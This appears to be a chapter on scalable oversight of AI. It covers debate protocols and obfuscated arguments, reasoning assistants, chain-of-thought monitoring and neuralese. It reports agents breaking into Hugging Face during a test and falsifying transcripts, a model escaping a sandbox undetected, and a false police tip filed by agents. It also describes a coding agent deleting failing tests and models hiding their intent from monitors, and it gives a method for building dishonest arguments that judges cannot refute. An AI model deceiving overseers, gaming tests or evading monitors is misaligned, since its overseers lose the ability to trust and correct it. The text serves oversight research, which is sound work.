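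Barnes and Christiano met this kind of problem when they ran debates with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't tailor its answer. If the opponent asks how often the trams run, the copy saved at the forecast will answer every three minutes and the copy saved at the cost estimate every six, unless the debater settled on one figure from the start. Barnes and Christiano also added a question to each round about which answer the statements support, to deal with true statements that together suggest something false. Both remedies let a judge see a fault in the whole argument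 by looking in one place, provided that the opponent suspects it.

### How small errors add up

Even honest workers make mistakes. Suppose that each of the 781 judgements in the transport tree is right 99 per cent of the time, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake spoils the recommendation. On average the tree would contain nearly eight mistakes, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99⁷⁸¹, or about 0.04 per cent.

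Repeating the checks helps a lot if the checkers make mistakes independently. When three people judge each question and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The chance that the whole tree is right then rises to about 79 per cent.

| Checks per question | One question right | All 781 right | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
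| One | 99% | 0.04% | 390 |
| Three, independent | 99.97% | 79% | 1,170 |
| Three, with a tenth of each checker's errors common to all | 99.88% | 38% | 1,170 |
| Three, with all errors in common | 99% | 0.04% | 1,170 |
| Five, independent | 99.999% | 99% | 1,950 |

The gain shrinks quickly when checkers make the same mistakes, as copies of one person or one model are likely to do. A large tree may also favour persuasive errors. If someone near the bottom writes a wrong but very persuasive answer, each person above is more likely to pass it on. With enough branches, claims may reach the top because they are persuasive, even if everyone involved is trying to help.

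The assumption that any mistake spoils the answer is much too strict for some questions, though. Suppose instead that each answer in the tree depends on a majority of the five below it, so that two of the five can be wrong without changing it. If people still make independent mistakes in 1 per cent of their judgements, the final recommendation is right about 99 per cent of the time without repeated checks, because almost every lower mistake is outvoted. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends as much on the structure of the argument as on the care of the checkers. They accumulate in a proof that needs every line, as in the first tree, but tend to do so much less when a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

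### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Debate spares the judge most of this work only if the opponent knows where the error is, and a dishonest debater can build an argument that hides its location from the opponent.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice defends a false claim, F: "the tram design will cost less than the bus design." Bob knows from experience of many such projects that F is false. Alice picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false as far as either of them can tell, such as "the ground under the old harbour is firm". She then makes two claims:

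1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true (in symbols, A ⇒ F).

Together they imply F, so one of them must be false. In logic an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. If the ground is firm, claim 2 is therefore false, and if it isn't, claim 1 is false. Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't say which claim to attack without knowing about the ground. If he guesses, Alice splits that claim again, using a new uncertain statement, B or C:

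| Claim | Supports | False only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: B ⇒ A | Claim 1 | A is false and B is true |
| 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | Claim 1 | A is false and B is false |
| 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | Claim 2 | A is true and C is true |
| 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | Claim 2 | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, the full tree has 1,024 claims at the bottom, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9 per cent of the time, and even if she checks 100, she has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

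An honest argument for a true conclusion can look almost the same. It may also have 1,024 claims, all of them true, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who objects but can't point to an error.

The tram example, with its nested conditionals, is artificial, but the same method works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily support a false answer.

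Barnes and Christiano also describe a mathematical case, though they doubt it would defeat debate in practice. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point X and none above it. Her opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but he cannot say which without making progress on finding a factor. In this case, though, he could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find, so the judge would give little weight to his failure to locate one.

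Barnes and Christiano found the ordinary-language cases more worrying. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they studied, including those about icebergs and a ball on a string. Both the dishonest and the honest arguments were long and depended on many claims. Two honest arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree written out, and the biggest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of her own view of a physics claim. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could spot the flaws, so it's unclear how many of these arguments a better opponent could refute.

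The problem greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. The 2018 theorem that debate can reach PSPACE assumed perfect debaters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust roughly the answers in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may also make random choices. For those answers, the debaters could write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every line for errors. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system's own computation may be short while the version that people can judge is too long for the system to write out. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and people cannot always tell such a split from a good one without examining the whole tree of sub-questions.

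### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob only has to give a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judges whether the claim is true.

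If Alice says that Bob's probability p for a claim is too low, she scores 1 − p if the claim proves true and −p if it proves false. Suppose she has made five claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks, she gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 once in five, so on average she gains nothing. If Alice instead knows that all five are true, she gains 0.2 whichever she picks. The scoring therefore separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones by showing whether Alice knows more than Bob's probabilities reflect, which the judge could not tell from the arguments alone.

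In the earlier rounds no person has judged the claim, so the payoffs depend on how Bob's probability for it compares with what his probabilities for its sub-claims imply. If he wrongly doubts a true claim and later changes his mind, Alice can profit from the inconsistency. The stakes grow each round so that this profit outweighs whatever an honest Alice lost before. She also receives an opening payment based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, which rewards her for answering correctly.

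An honest Alice can count on winning only under two conditions. First, she must be able to answer every sub-question in her decomposition correctly. Second, the decomposition must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is some modest number. An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims has a ρ of 100. Bob could give each sub-claim a 99 per cent chance of being true and still maintain that the conclusion is certainly false, because his estimates are consistent with exactly one sub-claim being wrong. Alice would gain only 0.01 by correcting him.

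When stability fails, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he will also defeat some true ones. This is safe, but it is less of an advance than it may appear, because a judge could always protect herself from obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything too long to check. The hard part was accepting long arguments that are sound, which the protocol does only when they are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and use their protocol for claims that rest on a large body of uncertain evidence.

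The guarantee covers Alice's average score over many questions, so a particular wrong answer may go undetected. The proof shows that a good Bob exists who needs only somewhat more computation than Alice, but its method of constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him another way. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the main theorem first defined stability.

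### What a fragile argument costs to check

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues there. He picks it at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know where the error is.

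Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because two-thirds of the published studies support it, and a majority decides. If the majority doesn't support it, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in its favour must be wrong. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one at random, which corresponds to a ρ of 4. But if she claims that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

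If the argument has d levels, one debate has a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ of exposing a false answer. In the transport tree, d is 4. If every answer needs only a majority of the five answers below it to be true, and Alice says all five are, ρ is 5/3 and one debate has at least a 13 per cent chance of exposing a false recommendation. Twenty-two debates would raise this to 95 per cent and take the judge about 55 hours, compared with 390 for checking the whole tree. If every answer needs all five to be true, ρ is 5 and the chance falls to 1 in 625. Reaching 95 per cent would take nearly 1,900 debates and about 4,700 hours, far longer than checking the whole tree.

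Li and colleagues prove that for an argument with sensitivity ρ at every step, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements if it treats those judgements as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they arrive at their answers. All earlier theory of debate makes the same assumption. In other areas of computer science, researchers have obtained much stronger results by using knowledge of how the black box works, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this for human judgement, since it would be like reading the code of a person's mind. They see more hope in relaxing the assumption less, or in using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

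Li and colleagues also describe a July 2026 proposal by Chen, Kalai and Xi that needs no second debater. It works if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is close to stability, and there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to meet the second. It is still unknown how many important decisions have stable arguments. A city might support its choice of transport network with many independent studies, but if the design fails when one tunnel floods, correct judgements about the rest of the network cannot make up for an error about that tunnel.

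## The view that specialised AI assistants can strengthen human reasoning

Debate and decomposition reduce a hard question to pieces that a person can already judge. Supporters of reasoning assistants, AI tools built to help a person think or check, want to increase what the person can judge as fast as the work gets harder. The engineer who has 72 seconds to review each of a coding agent's 2,000 weekly changes could keep up with 4,000 if a tool let her judge equally well in 36 seconds. If the agent's output then doubled again, she would need to halve her review time again. In the October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, described the same race on a larger scale. He asked how people's ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it.

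### From Engelbart's clerk to Elicit

The idea is much older than language models. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that the complexity of people's problems was growing even faster than population and economic output. In his view, people solve complex problems only because tools, language, methods and training break those problems into steps small enough for a human mind. He imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". While the architect designs a building on a hillside, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. The architect stores the design together with the thinking behind it, so that a client or another architect can go through both. Engelbart wanted researchers to make the quickest improvements first and use them to develop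 the next.

Ought, which ran the relay experiment with programming puzzles, applied similar thinking to machine learning. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for judging an AI system by its steps when results arrive too late to help, as with a thirty-year forecast. People often trust a process before they see its results, as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought gives the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. She makes the question precise and searches for studies. She checks whether each study's participants resembled her, whether it was a randomised trial or a review of such trials, and whether it had serious flaws. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain.

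Ought built Elicit from component steps like these, and Elicit later became a separate company. Most of its users ask about the scientific literature, but the 2025 talk demonstrated an unfinished version by exploring what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. This version prompts the user to specify which sources and outcomes matter, then returns a table of outcomes, such as a court blocking the attempt, with a probability, political consequences and a timeline for each. The user can open the plan that produced the table, or click on an entry to see the quotation behind it.

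The idea also attracted funding in 2025, when the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks' work on pilot tools. Much of the argument came from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can speed up particular helpful tools instead of waiting for general progress to produce them. A gain of a few months could matter a great deal if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it addresses. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen candidate tools, including scenario planning on demand and automated briefings for people facing a particular decision.

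### What the assistants take in and give back

| Assistant | Takes in | Gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | An answer, plan or piece of code | Possible flaws and where they are |
| Evidence finder | A question or claim | Sources, with the relevant passages |
| Question splitter | A broad question | Smaller questions and a way to combine the answers |
| Explainer | A long argument | A shorter version, ideally linked to the original |
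| Forecaster | A question about the future | Probabilities |
| Investigator | A type of behaviour and a model to examine | Situations in which the model behaves that way |

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines an AI critic that marks misleading passages while someone reads. It would split the text into stated and implied claims, fetch passages from the cited works, and run programs that detect faults such as selective quotation. It would estimate how much each fault matters and display only the most useful warnings. If someone reads thirty pages an hour, with twenty sentences to a page, and the critic makes five language-model calls of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per sentence, it would use three million tokens an hour. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. Few people would pay that for everything they read, but it is a small expense for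 a report that will decide how a city spends its money.

Evidence finders can start from a question, as Elicit does, or work backwards from a claim. A citation checker compares a sentence with the study it cites and shows the two passages side by side. Provenance tracing, another of Forethought's proposals, would follow a claim through every intermediate source to the original data. Errors can build up from one source to the next, as they can between the steps of a large decomposition.

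Explainers have to fit a long argument into a person's limited working memory. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, notes that people manage detail by grouping it under familiar concepts, such as "inflation" or "pneumonia", and argues that AI explanations should use the same concepts. Any shorter version leaves something out, so an overseer also needs to be able to check the full text.

A forecaster is most useful to a decision-maker when it gives a probability for each option, such as the chance that a tram line opens on time under each of two contracts. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden also suggests tools that examine the overseer's own thinking. Such a tool could search a record of someone's opinions for contradictions, or for cases where the person demands stronger evidence from one side than from the other. This might help with the biases that human judges share, which debate does not remove.

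Investigators examine a model's behaviour instead of a particular answer. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes two tools from the research organisation Transluce that work in sequence. The first, Docent, takes many transcripts and a loose description of a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", and returns a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Human experts can then correct the procedure. The second, an investigator agent, learns by trial and error to write inputs that produce the behaviour, using the procedure to determine its reward. One such agent found a conversation in which a model encouraged a distressed user to self-harm.

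The agent can learn very little from behaviour this rare, because almost every attempt scores zero. Transluce therefore rewards the agent with a mathematical lower bound, estimated with help from a separate model, that rises more smoothly as the agent gets closer to the behaviour. Finding one bad conversation doesn't show how often real users would have it. To estimate that, Transluce looks to records of real use, where it can get them, and to simulated users.

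### The case for narrow tools, and against them

An assistant's performance is easier to measure on a narrow task. Suppose developers test a citation checker on 1,000 citations, 100 of which experts have found to misrepresent their source. If it flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 accurate ones, an overseer knows that it misses one bad citation in ten and that a third of its warnings are false alarms. To get similar figures for a general assistant that answers "Is this report right?", developers would need a large collection of long reports that experts had already judged reliably.

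Forecasts are also easy to score once the outcomes are known. A common penalty is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster that states 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that states 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.25. Honest probabilities therefore do best in the long run. Finnveden points out that developers can train a model only on material from before a certain date and test it on what happened next, which is hard to do with people. Scores also help developers improve a tool, so *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends investing in ways to grade the tasks that matter.

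Koon gives a different reason for using many tools. When an assistant recommends a conclusion and then defends it, people may rely on it too much or too little, and the explanation may do little to improve their own understanding. He prefers tools that supply evidence for and against an idea people are considering and leave the conclusion to them. People can then decide where in their reasoning to use each tool. However, a tool's good score on a narrow task doesn't guarantee that people will judge better with it than without it. Only trials with people can establish whether they do.

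The main objection to specialised tools is that a general model may do each job better. Ought acknowledges that the history of machine learning supports this view. Programs for recognising images and processing language once consisted of separate, carefully designed parts, until models trained as a whole on the final result overtook them. Researchers call this pattern the "bitter lesson". Training a model as a whole also makes its parts harder to check. The game-playing program MuZero contains a component that looks like a model of how the game will unfold. Because its developers trained all its components together to win, that component need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret or test separately.

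Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a specialised add-on obsolete, but considers some add-ons worth building if they help during a critical period. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) recommends concentrating on problems that extra computing power won't solve and that companies have little reason to work on. It suggests, for example, testing which arguments, and which ways of splitting a question, help people find the truth when answers are hard to verify.

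Much of this disagreement disappears if "specialised" refers to the job instead of the model. Developers can give a general model only the job of checking citations and test it on the 1,000 examples. When a better model comes out, they can repeat the test, switch models and keep the same side-by-side display. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so it is safer to check a report with a model from a different developer, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes.

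### Checking a report with three tools

Suppose an education official with no medical training receives an 80-page AI-written report. It recommends that schools offer iron tablets to all girls aged 12 to 15 to improve their concentration, and it cites 140 studies. Reading the report takes her two hours and forty minutes. Checking a citation takes about ten minutes, so checking all of them would take more than 23 hours, and she has one working day.

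She begins with a question splitter. It returns six claims that the recommendation depends on, with page numbers:

1. Many girls in this age group have low iron.
2. The tablets correct it.
3. Girls who take them concentrate better.
4. The side effects are mild.
5. Pupils will keep taking the tablets.
6. The cost is reasonable.

Eighteen of the 140 citations support these claims. The official adds a seventh claim that the tool left out, which is that parents will accept schools handing out tablets. She knows from an earlier dental scheme that they may not.

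Next she runs the citation checker. It flags nine citations, including two of the eighteen that support the main claims. Three are false alarms and five are minor slips, but one affects the whole recommendation. According to the report, tablets improved girls' concentration, but the passage from the study shows that every girl in it already had low iron. She can see the difference without medical training. Since the tool misses about one bad citation in ten, she also checks the other sixteen citations that support the main claims. The 25 checks take her a little over four hours.

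Finally, a critic returns three objections:

- The report never compares tablets for everyone with testing girls first and treating only those who need it.
- A trial of side effects may have used an unsuitable statistical method.
- The report ignores boys.

She agrees with the first objection and drops the third, because her department had asked only about girls. She can't assess the second, so she sends it to a medical statistician, who now has one trial to examine instead of 80 pages.

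The official has made all the decisions about what happens to the report. She judged that a result for girls with low iron does not justify treating everyone, and she chose which objections to pursue. Even if the statistician finds the trial sound, the official will still have to weigh better concentration for some pupils against stomach upsets for others. She also has to decide whether the department asked the right question. If pupils are tired because the school day starts too early, a perfect report on iron tablets will not help them, and a tool that checks only the report is unlikely to identify this problem.

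The example also depends on the tools finding the faults. If the critic had missed the comparison with testing, she might have approved a corrected report that was still bad advice, and her day's work would have looked just as thorough.

### Trust and persuasion

People who favour reasoning assistants expect them to become easy to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to make strong tools quickly. Getting people to trust the right tools will remain difficult, as will making sure the tools lead to the truth where nobody can easily verify it. A forecasting tool can earn trust through its record, but there may be no such record for conceptual work, because people are poor at telling real clarifications from ones that merely feel satisfying. A tool trained on what its users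 find helpful could learn to persuade them, much as models trained on ratings can learn to please raters. If other AI systems judged the tool, small errors might grow from one system to the next, a problem that recursive reward modelling also leaves open.

People can also come to trust the wrong tool. An early, mediocre assistant may attract many users and then keep them by recommending itself over its rivals, which its maker has a commercial reason to encourage. Forethought adds that the problem can reinforce itself, since people with poor information are less able to recognise a better source.

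Forethought proposes openness as a protection. Outsiders should be able to inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, and institutions with different political loyalties could each train a truth-seeking system and see whether the results agree. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that fairness would be enough, because half the public might consider even a completely unbiased tool left-wing and the other half right-wing. The reader suggested building a separate language model and publishing all its training data. That would help experts more than the general public because, as Finnveden notes, people who lack the technical background or the time have to rely on a track record or on someone they trust.

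An AI system that can work out which example will help a particular reader understand a true claim can also work out which one will persuade that reader of a false claim. Forethought's 2024 article therefore proposes comparing how well a system persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything at all. Methods such as debate could widen the gap between the two by letting people dismiss unsupported statements while accepting those whose arguments have passed spot checks. Another proposal is to train AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false.

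Assistants that filter what people read could protect them from manipulation, but Finnveden sees a danger in this filtering. Some users will ask to be shielded from views they find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Communities could also press their members to use such filters.

### Advice on whether to slow AI development

Some supporters hope that good AI advice could influence the development of AI itself. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber (2026) imagines AI advisers that help decision-makers across society by simulating policies and mapping their likely consequences. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. If an uncontrolled explosion were likely, a sound adviser should recognise the danger and recommend against it, and people with good reason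 to trust that advice could act on it together. This scenario requires advisers that are powerful but not superhuman and that broadly share human aims, or else well-designed tools with no aims of their own.

Finnveden wants such advice soon for a similar reason. Very few people want AI to seize power, so he thinks most of the danger comes from people who underestimate the risk. He wrote in Forethought's 2024 article that he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This assumes decision-makers would act on those beliefs, but a company or government may go ahead despite accurate advice if it believes its rivals will continue.

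Goldhaber describes several ways the plan could fail. Developers have an incentive to train assistants not to raise concerns about AI development. An assistant may flatter a user who wants to go ahead, when it should behave more like a doctor, who serves a patient's health but also has duties to the public. Different groups may rely on different assistants, so that some heed a warning while others continue at speed. Goldhaber is more optimistic about shared institutions, such as structured debate between AI systems, than about improving individual models.

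Finnveden suggests building trust before anyone knows what the advice will be. People may agree today that a forecasting method with a good record deserves weight, but they will be harder to persuade once its forecasts contradict their views. Early agreement would make it more awkward to reject the method later, though people could still do so.

AI also may not become good at this kind of advice in time. One reader of Goldhaber's proposal observed that AI currently needs far more data to learn than people do, so it lags in fields where feedback is scarce, including the long-term strategy that this decision calls for. Researchers could close the gap by making AI learn from much less data, but that would probably make it more capable at everything else. An effort to build better advisers could therefore speed up the AI development that those advisers might recommend against.

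## Whether to restrict reasoning people cannot follow or to certify its results

Decomposition, debate and reasoning assistants help people follow more AI reasoning, but some reasoning may remain impossible for anyone to follow, however much help they have. One answer is that developers should restrict such reasoning by requiring AI systems to reason in words that people can read, even if other designs were more capable. The opposite answer is that nobody needs to follow the reasoning as long as people can test the result.

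### Reading an AI system's plans

A language model working on a hard problem usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass 40 tests, but it can't fix the last three faults, so it deletes the tests that reveal them. Every remaining test passes, and its action log shows three deleted files, which could be routine tidying. If the chain of thought contains the sentence "I can't fix these, so I'll remove the tests", an overseer can tell what happened without understanding the program.

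In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's chain of thought during coding tasks to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored. They found that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, even though the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored. The main attraction for oversight is that a person or a weak model can recognise a plan to cheat in a solution that neither could have written.

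In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for protecting this source of evidence. They called it a unique but fragile opportunity and accepted that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as it does with every other known method of oversight. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak gave two reasons why this monitoring works. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have to write down intermediate results to solve difficult problems, and they are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

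An incident in July 2026 strengthened the case for restricting reasoning people cannot follow. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time, so OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Even so, the investigators had little other evidence, because they could not question the main model involved.

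Monitors that see only actions are also missing more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. According to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out in the weakest simulated sandbox, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures overstate the everyday risk, since AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excluded the 64 per cent of trials in which the model refused. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

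Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny. One incident they list is a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. Anyone assigning responsibility for it would want to know whether an agent mistook an exercise for a real crime or set out to deceive the police, because the fault and the remedy would differ. The tip itself might read the same in both cases.

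Supporters of restriction accept that it may make AI systems slower, more expensive or less capable. They can argue that a developer who gives up an efficient but unreadable design can return to it once people have another way to see what a model is doing. No such method is ready. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside models and wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models working as agents over long chains of thought.

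### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A transformer turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed series of layers and produces one word, or part of a word. It then repeats the process with that word added to the text. The number of layers, called the depth, limits how much the model can work out between one word and the next, so it has to write intermediate steps of a long calculation in words that people can read.

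A technique called recurrent depth relaxes this limit by running some layers several times before the model produces the next word. If a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them four times, it does 250 layers' worth of computation for each word, although the developer has to store only 100 layers. A more radical design would pass the numbers straight back to the first layer without producing words, a form of reasoning researchers call "neuralese". This is attractive because 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each could carry up to 160,000 bits of information, while one word chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17. However, nobody can reliably read such numbers.

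In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. The method reduces the computing power each prompt needs, and businesses were complaining at the time about the cost of the best models (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report, but said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could work out little in one step (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Astra therefore still has to put much of its reasoning into words.

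AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. Recurrent depth may explain only part of this improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. A ban on recurrent depth would not remove that cause, and developers are unlikely to stop making models better at prediction.

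### Training that rewards how the reasoning looks

Reasoning can stay in plain English and still lose its value as evidence. Suppose developers use a monitor to search chains of thought for plans to cheat, and penalise the model in training whenever the monitor finds one. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. Either way, the monitor finds fewer plans and the training looks successful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

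The penalty is very tempting because it removes the visible problem with little effort. Developers can also cause the same damage by accident. Korbak lists indirect effects of training as a separate threat from direct pressure on the reasoning. For instance, if raters reward polite and confident answers, politeness and confidence may spread to the reasoning that comes before the answers.

Leaving the reasoning alone also carries some risk. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's working legible, and VentureBeat describes earlier research in which such training led models to abandon readable English for shortcuts that people could not understand. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI expects the chains of thought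 of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Eight months before the study, it had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. Some chains of thought already omit factors that influenced the answer.

Developers can safely reward clear explanations if they keep the explanations separate from the chain of thought. A model could reason privately without restrictions, then write a tidier account for the user, and developers would apply training only to that account. This makes the answer easier to check but provides no evidence of what the model was trying to do.

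### What companies had promised by late 2026

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing. By November 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing it in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the EU's code of practice for AI developers makes monitorability part of a filing to the European Commission's AI Office.

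*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for companies to report. Two describe how natural the language of the reasoning is and how faithfully the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The other two measure how well monitoring works. In a 2026 audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company reported all four.

OpenAI's promises became more specific after the dispute over Astra. Pachocki wrote that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as being that it will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*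 that four outside organisations, including METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a joint commitment at the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Audits may reveal that a model has become unreadable, but promising to hold them is a much weaker commitment than promising not to build such a model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. That red line was a shared expectation that nobody outside the company could enforce.

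### Letting the world give the verdict

People often rely on things whose workings nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed it was effective. Supporters of certifying results would treat AI the same way. They argue that limiting AI to reasoning people can follow would rule out some of its most valuable discoveries. They add that even readable reasoning can mislead, whereas the result of a good test does not depend on how persuasive the system is.

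The simplest way to check an AI system's results is to wait for the outcome. A city can use an AI system to forecast its electricity demand without knowing how the system works, because it can compare the forecast with meter readings every evening. A good record is strong evidence that the system works on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence that it avoids rare failures. If serious errors occurred on 0.3 per cent of days, the system would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going 1,000 days without one. Waiting is also unsuitable when the first error would be a disaster.

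An experiment produces the outcome early and on a small scale. Suppose an AI system proposes a new coating for ships' hulls for reasons no chemist can follow. An engineer applies it to 20 of 40 steel panels, chosen at random, leaves all 40 in a harbour for a year and counts the barnacles. If the coated panels have far fewer, the coating is almost certainly the cause, whatever the reasoning behind it. The barnacle count does not show whether the coating poisons oysters, which someone would have to check separately.

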